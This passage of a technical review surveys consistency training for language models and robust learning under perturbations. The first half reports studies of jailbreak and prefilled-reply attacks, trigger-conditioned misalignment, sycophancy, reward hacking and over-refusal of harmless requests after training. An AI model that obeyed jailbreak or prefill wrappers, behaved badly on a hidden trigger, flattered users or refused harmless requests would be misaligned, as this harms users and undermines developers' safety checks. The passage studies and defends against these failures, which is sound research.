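The jailbreak results are more mixed. The training data contained only requests that the model refused when they were plain and fulfilled when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the ClearHarm test set, then the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests from WildJailbreak that the model answered. The older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family.

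| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% / 95.2% | 2.1% / 92.2% | 16.9% / 93.3% | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% / 93.3% | 3.5% / 90.5% | 13.5% / 95.2% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% / 98.1% | 33.7% / 92.4% | 72.4% / 100% | 3.9% / 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% / 97.1% | 11.0% / 89.4% | 56.3% / 100% | 6.1% / 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% / 98.1% | 2.9% / 73.1% | 52.2% / 95.2% | 11.2% / 87.5% |

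BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT on every model, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. After BCT, Gemini answered only 73% of them. ACT may have led to fewer refusals partly because it changed the model less, so the fairest comparison is on Gemma 2 2B, which answered almost the same share of harmless requests after either method. There, 2% of attacks succeeded after BCT and 17% after ACT. The extra refusals on Gemini are probably avoidable, since neither method trained on examples of harmless requests to answer, which developers normally include, and some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

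Training a model on its own answers matters more when the alternative is answers from a much older model. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers cut its exam accuracy from 90% to 66%. In the jailbreak test, the older answers came from a model only one generation behind. Training on them sometimes worked better than training on fresh answers, but exam accuracy was still 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than after BCT.

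Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer its clean answer to the answer it gave to the wrapped prompt. It was the best method against sycophancy on the smallest model, at 72%, and the worst on Gemini, where it lowered the rate from 86% to 73%. Using BCT and ACT together on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone. The team suspects that BCT's much larger gradients outweighed ACT's.

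BCT and ACT use the same pairs of prompts, so differences in their results can't come from one method having more information about the wrapper. But BCT trains the model on whole answers, while ACT trains it only on the part of the prompt after the wrapper.

BCT also has the weakness that its target answers are fixed before training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) instead has the model write new responses throughout training, and supervises them with the same model's predictions for the paired prompt. This reduced sycophancy from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for fine-tuning on fixed answers. It also largely avoided the losses that fixed answers caused elsewhere, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. How a model is trained on outputs can therefore matter as much as whether it is trained on outputs or internal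 states.

### More internal targets and more kinds of failure

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two internal penalties. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network, or MLP, which processes the result. One new penalty, MLPCT, compares the values inside the MLP for the two prompts. If these are u and v, the penalty is one minus their cosine similarity,

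1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖),

averaged over shared tokens and layers. The MLP's own weights stay fixed, so training has to change what attention passes to it. The other penalty, AttCT, applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the attention weights, which describe how much each token draws on each earlier one.

The study also covers four more failures:

- **Adopted personas.** The prompt contains harmless biographical facts about a historical or fictional person, and the model begins to answer as that person.
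- **Prefilled replies.** An attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them.
- **Repeated rejection.** A user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and the model's replies come to resemble emotional distress.
- **Conditional misalignment.** A model has learned harmful behaviour that mostly appears when a particular instruction is present.

The table gives results for all but the last, which the team tested only with BCT. Lower values are better throughout. The first row measures how much a user's suggestion raises the chance that the model picks the suggested answer, relative to the untrained model. Dashes mark combinations without a separate or consistent result.

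| Failure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, average of five models | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Successful jailbreaks, average of five models | 35% | 36% | – | 37% | 27% |
| Extra compliance due to prefilling, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 0% | 50% | – | 46% |
| Extra compliance due to prefilling, Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 0% | 80% | – | 36% |
| Distressed replies at turn 20, open-ended tasks | 62% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
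| Harmful persona adopted | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |

The first two rows conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT barely changed the jailbreak success rate in Gautam and colleagues' study (49% before and 51% after), but cut it from 76% to 11% in Irpan and colleagues' study. The difference in test prompts can hardly explain such a large gap. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and changed all the attention weights, whereas Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, with jailbreak data for this model that came from only 164 plain requests. BCT may need more training than it received there. AttCT also failed on one model, which its average doesn't show. Successful attacks on Qwen3 4B, which refused almost everything before training, rose from 6% to 27%.

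The result for prefilled replies is easier to explain. A language model computes its state at each token from that token and the ones before it. Words placed after the prompt therefore cannot affect the states within it, so the clean and wrapped states that an internal penalty compares are identical and the loss is zero. BCT trains the model's predictions within the reply, which the inserted words do affect. Its loss also included a small term for ordinary examples of refusals, which also helped. However, a zero loss cannot change a model, so ACT's rise from 36% to 80% on Gemma must come from some other part of the training.

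Most of a repeated-rejection conversation, including the model's earlier answers and the user's rejections, appears only in the wrapped version, so it is unclear which clean states it should match. Gautam and colleagues add that the internal penalties apply equally to every coordinate of the internal state, although only a few may affect the behaviour. BCT avoids both problems by training the model to imitate a calm answer. The internal penalties raised the share of distressed replies on open-ended tasks by 22 to 27 points, but fine-tuning on unrelated instructions raised it by 16, so much of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general. On mathematical puzzles, the internal penalties barely changed the rate, which was already high.

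Training with BCT on facts about one dictator protected the model against adopting the personas of all 44 people tested. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well, so the model had learned to disregard biographical facts in general. It also stopped adopting harmless personas, which some users would want it to adopt. MLPCT had the same effect, and it lowered the average safety score of the answers from 90 to 60 out of 100 when the persona was harmless.

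Conditional misalignment comes closest to a perfectly known perturbation, since the developers wrote the instruction that triggers it. They added it to the harmful training data so that the bad behaviour would not spread to ordinary use. Restoring the instruction brought the behaviour back in 29% to 40% of answers across three models. BCT with at most 200 pairs reduced the rate to nearly zero, while training on the same number of ordinary instructions helped only partly. On the main data set, BCT also protected against reworded and indirect versions of the instruction, which produced harmful answers at most 3% of the time.

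In a summary of their work, Gautam and colleagues recommend internal penalties when the wrapper alone causes the failure and every token after it has a clean counterpart. They recommend BCT when the failure develops over the reply. The prefilling result supports the recommendation of BCT well. The recommendation of internal penalties is less certain, because jailbreak wrappers meet both conditions and Irpan and colleagues found that BCT worked much better against them.

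### Training on one failure and testing on another

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether protecting Gemma 3 27B against one failure protects it against others. Lower numbers are again better. The distress column shows the average score, from 0 to 10, on mathematical puzzles, and the prefilling test used different requests from the one above.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Successful jailbreaks | Distress | Prefilling |
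|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52% |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34% |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34% |
| Repeated rejection, with BCT | 0.94 | unclear | 0.54 | 40% |

The paper reports the unclear entry, 87%, once as the rate of successful jailbreaks, which would mean that training made the model much less safe, and once as the rate of refusals, which would mean the opposite. Its warning that training against distress weakens refusals depends on the first reading.

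Training on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half and distress by four fifths, but had no effect on jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the failures share a structure, in which confident but misleading text pushes the model off course. This explanation is less convincing because the training didn't work on its own target. Fine-tuning on unrelated instructions also lowered the distress score, to 3.20, so general effects of fine-tuning may account for some of the transfer. The researchers say they picked the strongest methods for this test, and each row comes from one method on one model. The table is stronger evidence that side effects are common than that they can be predicted.

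### Hints that are sometimes right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared BCT, ACT and AttCT more fairly by training them on the same 1,213 questions. They added a fourth method, rate matching, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it. The ranking depended on the model. On Gemma 2 2B, BCT and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the effect of wrong hints, while the two internal penalties, ACT and AttCT, removed about half. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching removed nearly all of the effect and BCT removed the least.

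Despite their different rankings, the methods all reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong hints when the model didn't know the answer. On the same questions, the reduction for correct hints minus the reduction for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points. This follows from the objective, since a model can match its clean answers perfectly by ignoring every hint.

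A consistency penalty can only reduce the model's sensitivity, as with the sensor that always reads 1 too high. Training on wrapped prompts with the correct answers could instead teach a model how far to trust a hint. If users are right 90% of the time, a model that ignores their hints is ignoring useful evidence. But only 20% of hints in this training set were right, so even training on correct answers would have taught the model to distrust hints. Gupta and colleagues tried BCT targets that took account of whether the hint was right, but these mostly weakened the protection without making it more selective.

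The protection also depended on where the hint appeared in the prompt. Every training hint came before the question, and when the team moved hints to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of their effect, while BCT made Llama follow them slightly more. Among hints that the untrained Llama followed about equally often in either place, ACT removed 82% of the effect before the answer options and 17% after them, so stronger hints at the end don't explain the difference. Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. Training with hints in several places changes where the protection works, so a designer who knows the type of wrapper should also vary its position.

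All four methods did worse on five held-out types of hint, such as misleading worked examples, than on the trained type. Rate matching transferred best, although on Gemma much of its advantage came from a tendency to answer D. BCT hardly changed Llama's response to these hints.

### Faults already present in the clean answers

A method that copies a model's behaviour on clean inputs also copies any faults in that behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The faults were sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful data) and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over 20 runs for each combination.

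| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading pattern | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods increased sycophancy on average, but only ACT did so consistently, with sycophancy falling in just 10% of runs. It fell in 35% of BCT runs, which could be chance. Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking, so training doesn't always entrench a fault in the original model. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

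Irpan and colleagues had stated the same limitation and dealt with it by keeping only prompts that the model already handled safely. Africa and Mani agree that this explains why the earlier results were better, since ordinary models seldom give sycophantic answers to clean prompts. The details are less clear, because the clean prompt in their example of a sycophancy pair is a plain arithmetic question without a proposed answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. The increase may instead come from how the deliberately faulty models answer any such question.

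Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in raw Llama models but left it practically unchanged (−0.2) in those with instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A developer who applies BCT or ACT to a finished assistant therefore has less reason to worry about increasing sycophancy. However, the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The increase is small but regular enough to justify repeating safety tests afterwards.

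Augmentation with verified answers would not copy the model's faults, because the labels don't depend on its behaviour. But someone has to write or check those answers and keep them up to date, which consistency training avoids. Filtering the model's own answers is a compromise that requires a reliable way to recognise bad ones.

### Latent adversarial training

BCT and ACT both need examples of the wrapper. Latent adversarial training needs none, because it disturbs the model's internal states directly. If h(x) is the internal state at a chosen layer and g is the rest of the model, the objective is

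minimise E[ max ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), c) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

Adversarial training can perturb a model's internal states instead of its inputs. Any wrapper, including one that nobody has thought of, has to act through these states. If the change it causes is within the perturbation budget, training has already covered it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also argues that internal states represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so robustness at this level may last longer than robustness to particular inputs. The training data are statements about personality. A search finds the perturbation that pushes the model most strongly towards agreeing with an undesirable statement, and the model then learns to disagree despite it.

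The designer doesn't need to know the wrapper, but must supply an undesirable response for the search to target. The search also improves on ACT, which weights all coordinates equally, by concentrating on directions that change the model's behaviour. But the designer must choose the layer and ε without a wrapper to measure, and an unusual wrapper may move the internal state further than ε allows. Useful hints also move the state, so a large ε could make the model ignore good evidence.

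Evidence that latent adversarial training covers unforeseen failures is still limited. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures before release, which is a good reason to want a method that doesn't depend on a list of wrappers. It also lists latent adversarial training among the newer robustness methods that need more work. Irpan and colleagues consider the adversarial search a drawback because it complicates training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better trade-off between robustness and efficiency with a lighter version, which makes the method more practical but doesn't establish how far its protection extends. Gupta and colleagues' five held-out types of hint would be a suitable test, since BCT,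 ACT, AttCT and rate matching all protected less well against them than against the hint used in training.

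## How realistic is it to assume that the perturbation is known?

Designers often know what type of perturbation to expect, but seldom know its exact kernel. The perturbation's strength may vary, simulated noise may leave out part of the real noise, and several perturbations may occur together. Training on a broad range of perturbations, or on a model of the perturbation learned from field data, covers some of this uncertainty. Penalties need less information, but they also rely on assumptions that can be wrong.

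### Unknown strength

An agent trained at one perturbation strength can do poorly at another, even if the type stays the same. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) took a trained agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and continued training it while an attacker shifted its observations. Agents trained at a fixed strength did well at that strength but much worse at considerably weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained at strengths drawn at random between zero and a maximum were robust over a broader range.

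The designer still has to choose the maximum, and a perturbation that is too strong can make a task impossible. For example, a robot on open ground can recover from several bad readings, but on a narrow bridge it may fall whatever it has learned. Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the strength to the situation. If V is the reward an agent could still earn without an attack and V_worst the reward it could earn under the strongest attack, they choose a strength that leaves at least

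V_worst + α(V − V_worst)

within reach. With V = 100, V_worst = 20 and α = 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 68. This allows strong attacks on open ground and only weak ones on the bridge. An agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more than agents trained at fixed or random strengths, both with and without attacks. However, the comparison covers one robot with three training runs per setting, and the researchers chose α and the maximum strength after trying several values.

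A much larger study, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), measured how the benefit of robust training changes as perturbations grow. The main comparison tested 14 of the study's 17 robust reinforcement-learning algorithms and all six of its standard ones on 220 of its 273 perturbation configurations, which were divided into four levels of severity. For three simulated walking and running robots, the mildest level changed gravity by 10% and the most severe by 40%. The robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 0 usually means random behaviour and 100 an expert or other reference policy. Both groups' scores fell as the perturbations grew.

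This is only indirect evidence about perturbed observations, because the 220 configurations change the robot's body, its surroundings or its motor commands. Some of the lead also comes from better underlying algorithms rather than robust training. Three of the robust methods, which learn a model of the environment from recorded data, beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points but beat the algorithm they build on by only 2.5, with a margin of error that includes zero.

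### Algorithms designed for one type of perturbation

Chen and colleagues also tested whether algorithms do best on the type of perturbation they were designed for. They used 22 settings on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and tested each with algorithms that learn by acting and with algorithms that learn from recorded data, for a total of 44 configurations. The settings covered noisy and attacked observations, altered motor commands, changed physics and delays.

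Among algorithms that learn by acting, ATLA-SA performed best on both perturbed observations, for which Zhang and colleagues had introduced it, and altered motor commands. It combines a learned adversary, memory and a penalty. Domain randomisation, which draws new physical properties for the simulator in every training episode, performed best on changed physics and delayed commands. Among algorithms that learn from recorded data, the best one depended on the type of perturbation.

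Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of perturbation an algorithm was designed for does not reliably predict where it does best. Their results for algorithms that learn by acting are more encouraging than this suggests, since each of the two leading algorithms did best on the type it was designed for and on one other. All of these tests used a single robot, so the ranking may differ elsewhere.

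### Simulated noise and real noise

A simulated perturbation can have a different kernel from the real perturbation it is named after. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested programs that inspect photographs of products for faults such as missing or wrongly combined parts. To simulate dim light, they multiplied every pixel value by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. They point out that real dim light also adds sensor noise and uneven illumination, and that the product may move relative to the camera. Training on their darkened photographs would therefore cover only part of what dim light does, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes of lighting.

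Measurements can show whether simulated perturbations are at least realistic in strength. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with recordings from a real two-armed robot. The robot's commands arrived 83 ms late and had errors of about 0.020 radians. These values matched the second-mildest of the four simulated levels. They needed the recordings to tell whether the more severe levels represented ordinary use or went beyond it.

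### Conditions that vary during use

Even an accurately measured kernel can become outdated when conditions change, such as the lighting or camera position in a factory. Efe and Temizel simulated such changes by choosing at random whether to darken each test photograph, zoom out or leave it unaltered. They measured how often a detector gives a faulty product a higher fault score than a good one, where 50% would be chance.

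SALAD, one of the best detectors, was right 96.4% of the time on the original photographs. It averaged 85.6% when all the photographs in a test had the same perturbation, but only 62.3% on the mixture. Darkening or zooming out raised the anomaly scores it gave good products, often above those of faulty products in unaltered photographs. A factory that monitored its lighting and camera could correct much of this with a separate threshold for each condition. CSAD, another leading detector, fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, but separate thresholds could not correct most of that loss, because it occurred even when all the photographs had the same perturbation.

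### Several perturbations at once

Testing one perturbation at a time can make a system look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues combined several perturbations on two tasks, Hopper and Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. They tested the two strongest robust algorithms, ATLA-SA and RORL, which learns from recorded data and penalises sensitivity to small changes in its observations. The combination was worse than any single perturbation, and both algorithms fell below half of their normal score.

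The settings for Hopper are more realistic than those for Pusher. They come from a system for controlling a real humanoid robot and include changes in mass of less than 20%, noisy commands, occasional pushes and delays of one or two control steps (8 or 16 ms). These short delays alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that acts late falls over. The settings for Pusher are extreme, with up to 32 times the normal mass in the arm and 1,800 times the normal damping in its joints. They also move the goal by 25 cm, which changes the correct action and so isn't a perturbation in the sense used here.

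Combinations of perturbations are hard to test exhaustively, since five perturbations with four levels each give 1,024. Augmentation can draw combinations at random without listing them all, but only from perturbations the designer has thought of. A list of separate perturbations is not enough, as Tramèr and Boneh found when an attacker mixed weaker versions of two attacks that their network had been trained on.

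### Opponents and changes of meaning

An opponent who adapts can choose whatever perturbations the training left out, so there is no fixed kernel to learn. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters for agents that act on images. Most earlier attacks changed each pixel by a limited amount, so the picture still showed the same things in the same places. Sun and colleagues instead used an image generator to change the content while keeping the picture realistic. In a driving simulator, they removed a pedestrian from the image of a crossing, or made it look as if the car had already passed the crossing.

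The table compares an unprotected agent with two kinds of protected agent. The first was trained with the same kind of penalty as SA-PPO. The second, DP-DQN, combines a cautious policy with a program that tries to reconstruct the true image from recent ones. Each cell gives two rewards, the first for when the attacker altered objects in the true scene and the second for when the attacker invented a consistent but false sequence of images.

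| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Unprotected | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| Penalty | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| Reconstruction (DP-DQN) | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |

On Freeway, a video game, DP-DQN earned a reward of about 29 when attacks changed each pixel by up to 15/255 of its range. Its reward fell to 21.8 or 10.6 when attacks changed what the picture showed. The penalty also helped on Freeway, but in the driving simulator the penalised agent did worse than the unprotected one. These are averages over ten runs against an attacker who knows the agent's policy and defences and the true state of the world, which is more than many real attackers would know.

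A larger perturbation budget would not solve this problem. If the budget included removing a pedestrian, the penalty would push the car to act the same way whether or not someone was on the crossing. Augmentation would have a similar effect, since training the car to brake when shown pictures of an empty crossing would teach it to stop at empty crossings. The car should still brake because the pedestrian is there, but the picture no longer shows them, so the car needs information from elsewhere, such as a second sensor or earlier images. Sun and colleagues note that a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes is inconsistent with what the agent saw before, and that a single true image can expose an invented sequence. But DP-DQN already used the four previous images and still lost much of its reward.

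### Training and test perturbations that overlap

Experiments can overstate how robust augmentation makes a model if the test perturbations also appear in training. Efe and Temizel examined this in their fault detector, which learns from photographs of good products and from copies edited to contain faults. Its full training procedure includes darkening and zooming out over the same ranges as the test, so they also trained a version of the detector without changes in brightness or zoom.

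| Detector | Original photographs | Mixed conditions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 94.9% | 94.1% | 0.8 |
| Training without the overlap | 93.2% | 92.5% | 0.7 |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% | 29.6 |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% | 34.1 |

The overlap raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the original photographs and by 1.6 in mixed conditions, so it hardly affected the loss of accuracy between the two. The detector's robustness therefore does not depend on training on the test perturbations. The result for full training could not have shown this, because a small loss on familiar perturbations is little evidence of a small loss on unfamiliar ones. The second version was still trained on blurred and noisy images, which may have contributed to its robustness.

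*RobustRLlib* has a smaller overlap. For the walking and running robots, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% in training, and the mildest tests changed each by 10%. Only the more severe tests, with changes of 20% to 40%, show whether the protection extends beyond the training range.

### Training on a broad range

If the designer knows the family of perturbations but not its parameters, the simplest reply is to draw the parameters at random. With parameters θ, the training kernel becomes the mixture

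T(y|x) = E[ T_θ(y|x) ], with θ drawn from a chosen range.

This is domain randomisation applied to observations. It is still augmentation, and it minimises the average loss over the range.

The sensor that reads too high shows what a wider range gains and costs. Suppose the designer expects an offset s somewhere between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. The best line is then f(y) = 3 + (6/7)(y − 2.5), and its total squared error on the two points is

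0.65 + 1.47(s − 1)².

At s = 1, the new line's error is 0.65, whereas training on exactly that offset would have reduced it to 0. But the new line beats the line trained with a slope penalty for any offset between about 0.33 and 2.23, compared with 0.58 to 1.5 for the line trained only on s = 1. Augmentation with a broad range can still do worse than the penalty outside that range. At an offset of 3, the new line's error is 6.5 and the penalised line's is 4.2.

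An agent with memory can avoid some of the performance loss if earlier observations show which perturbation is present, so ATLA-SA has access to the last 100 observations.

A high reward over a broad range of conditions does not guarantee safe behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer while varying friction, mass, damping and delay, then tested it outside the training ranges. It opened the drawer about as reliably as the best method, SPiDR, which succeeded 99.6% of the time, but it never kept the strain on its joints within the allowed limit. SPiDR also trained on randomised physics but added an explicit penalty for uncertain safety, and it stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

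### Learning the perturbation from field data

Some perturbations have no convenient formula. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) propose learning them from examples. Their method needs two sets of images, such as street signs in clear weather and in light snow. The snowy images don't need labels, and the two sets don't need to show the same signs. An image-translation network uses both sets to learn a function G(x, δ) that adds snow to a clear image x, where δ is a short list of numbers that controls the amount and appearance of the snow. The classifier then trains on clear images and on snowy versions of them made with the most harmful of ten random draws of δ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also argues for learning G when nobody can specify the variation in advance.

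In the main test, G was trained on unperturbed images and images perturbed at level 2 out of 5, and the classifiers were tested on levels 3 to 5. The comparison classifiers were trained on labelled unperturbed and level 2 images. Each cell shows accuracy at level 3, then at level 5.

| Perturbation | Training on real mild examples | Training on a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% / 60.9% | 88.0% / 70.7% |
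| Haze | 55.2% / 47.5% | 83.9% / 70.1% |
| Rain | 72.7% / 66.9% | 80.7% / 74.8% |
| Loss of colour | 87.9% / 78.8% | 90.5% / 89.4% |

The learned model gave better results throughout, with fewer labels. Images of light snow were enough to prepare a classifier for heavier snow, which is useful because blizzards are harder to photograph. Some of the gain may come from choosing the most harmful of ten versions rather than from the learned model, since the comparison classifiers did not do this with the same images.

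Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the perturbation. A generator g learns to turn the clean image x and a short code z into the perturbed image. The learned set of perturbations is

{ g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The budget ε now limits the change in the code instead of the change in pixels. A small change in the code might turn fog into blur, even though every pixel changes. Wong and Kolter prove that if the generator trains well enough, the set contains close matches for real perturbed images and gives them a high probability. Adversarial training needs the close matches so that it doesn't miss real perturbations, and augmentation needs the high probability because it draws from the set at random.

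They tested the method on twelve severe corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs and on about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting. For the real scenes, the task was to identify the material in each part of the picture.

| Training | Same corruptions | Three new corruptions | Real lighting | Worst lighting in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed photographs themselves | 87.7% | 85.0% | 45.2% | 27.1% |
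| Random samples from the learned set | 90.5% | 89.6% | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 90.3% | 89.9% | 41.7% | 35.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the learned set was more useful than the corrupted photographs it was learned from, possibly because the generator can also produce mixtures of corruptions. On real lighting, training on the photographs themselves gave better average accuracy. Adversarial training on the learned set did best in the worst case, but the test drew its worst cases from that same set, so training and test overlapped again. A designer who already has real perturbed examples with labels should therefore try training on them directly before building a generator. Both approaches require someone to record the perturbation first, which rules out perturbations that have never occurred.

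### Responding after deployment

A system can also adapt to a perturbation after deployment. Efe and Temizel mention test-time adaptation, in which a detector uses the incoming images to correct for a change in conditions, but they did not test it on their detector. Adaptation would suit conditions that drift, but correct answers are often unavailable during use, so it may be impossible to check whether an update has helped. An attacker who controls the inputs could also influence the updates.

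Filtering the observations is a simpler response that leaves the policy unchanged. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 configurations of attacks and defences on simulated spacecraft landing and motorway driving. Averaging recent observations consistently worked well, but some common filters did more harm than the attacks they were meant to counter.

Filters also depend on assumptions about the perturbation. Averaging the last three readings reduces independent errors by a factor of about 1.7 (√3), but it does not reduce a constant offset, and it delays a steadily changing reading by one step. This delay may be harmless for a slow vehicle but dangerous for a balancing robot such as Hopper, which lost most of its score when its commands were one or two steps late.

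### What a penalty assumes

Many penalties and budgets use a norm to define which changes are small, but the size of a change can be a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues tested a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, controlled by a large model that takes in camera images and instructions. The robot kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. The blur changed the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. A budget large enough to include the brightness change would also make the penalty cover a vast number of other changes, most of which will never occur. These results come from one model and one task, and performance here means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration.

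The units of measurement also affect a norm. If a designer expresses a distance in centimetres instead of metres, the derivative with respect to that distance becomes 100 times smaller and its squared contribution to a Jacobian penalty 10,000 times smaller. Designers usually correct for this by dividing each input by its typical spread. This treats an error of one typical spread as equally likely in every input, but such an error may be less likely in a precise motor sensor than in a cheap distance sensor.

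The next table shows the values of the budget ε and the weight λ that Chen and colleagues used for the penalties on changes in the agent's actions.

| Robot | ATLA-SA, ε / λ | RORL, ε / λ |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 / 0.3 | 0.005 / 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 / 0.3 | 0.01 / 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.001 / 0.1 |

Within each algorithm, λ varies tenfold across three fairly similar robots. HalfCheetah has the largest budget with ATLA-SA and the smallest with RORL. The two algorithms learn in different ways, so their values are not directly comparable, but a designer clearly cannot copy a setting from one robot or algorithm to another. These robots are simulated, so there are no real sensor errors to derive the values from.

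A consistency penalty still assumes a perturbation kernel, even in the lexicographic method, which is meant for unknown kernels. A Jacobian penalty instead assumes that changes are small and that every direction matters equally.

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Sensor recordings can show whether an assumed kernel is realistic and can suggest a budget, but they seldom determine λ. Setting λ by an acceptable loss of clean performance does not show how much robustness it will provide.
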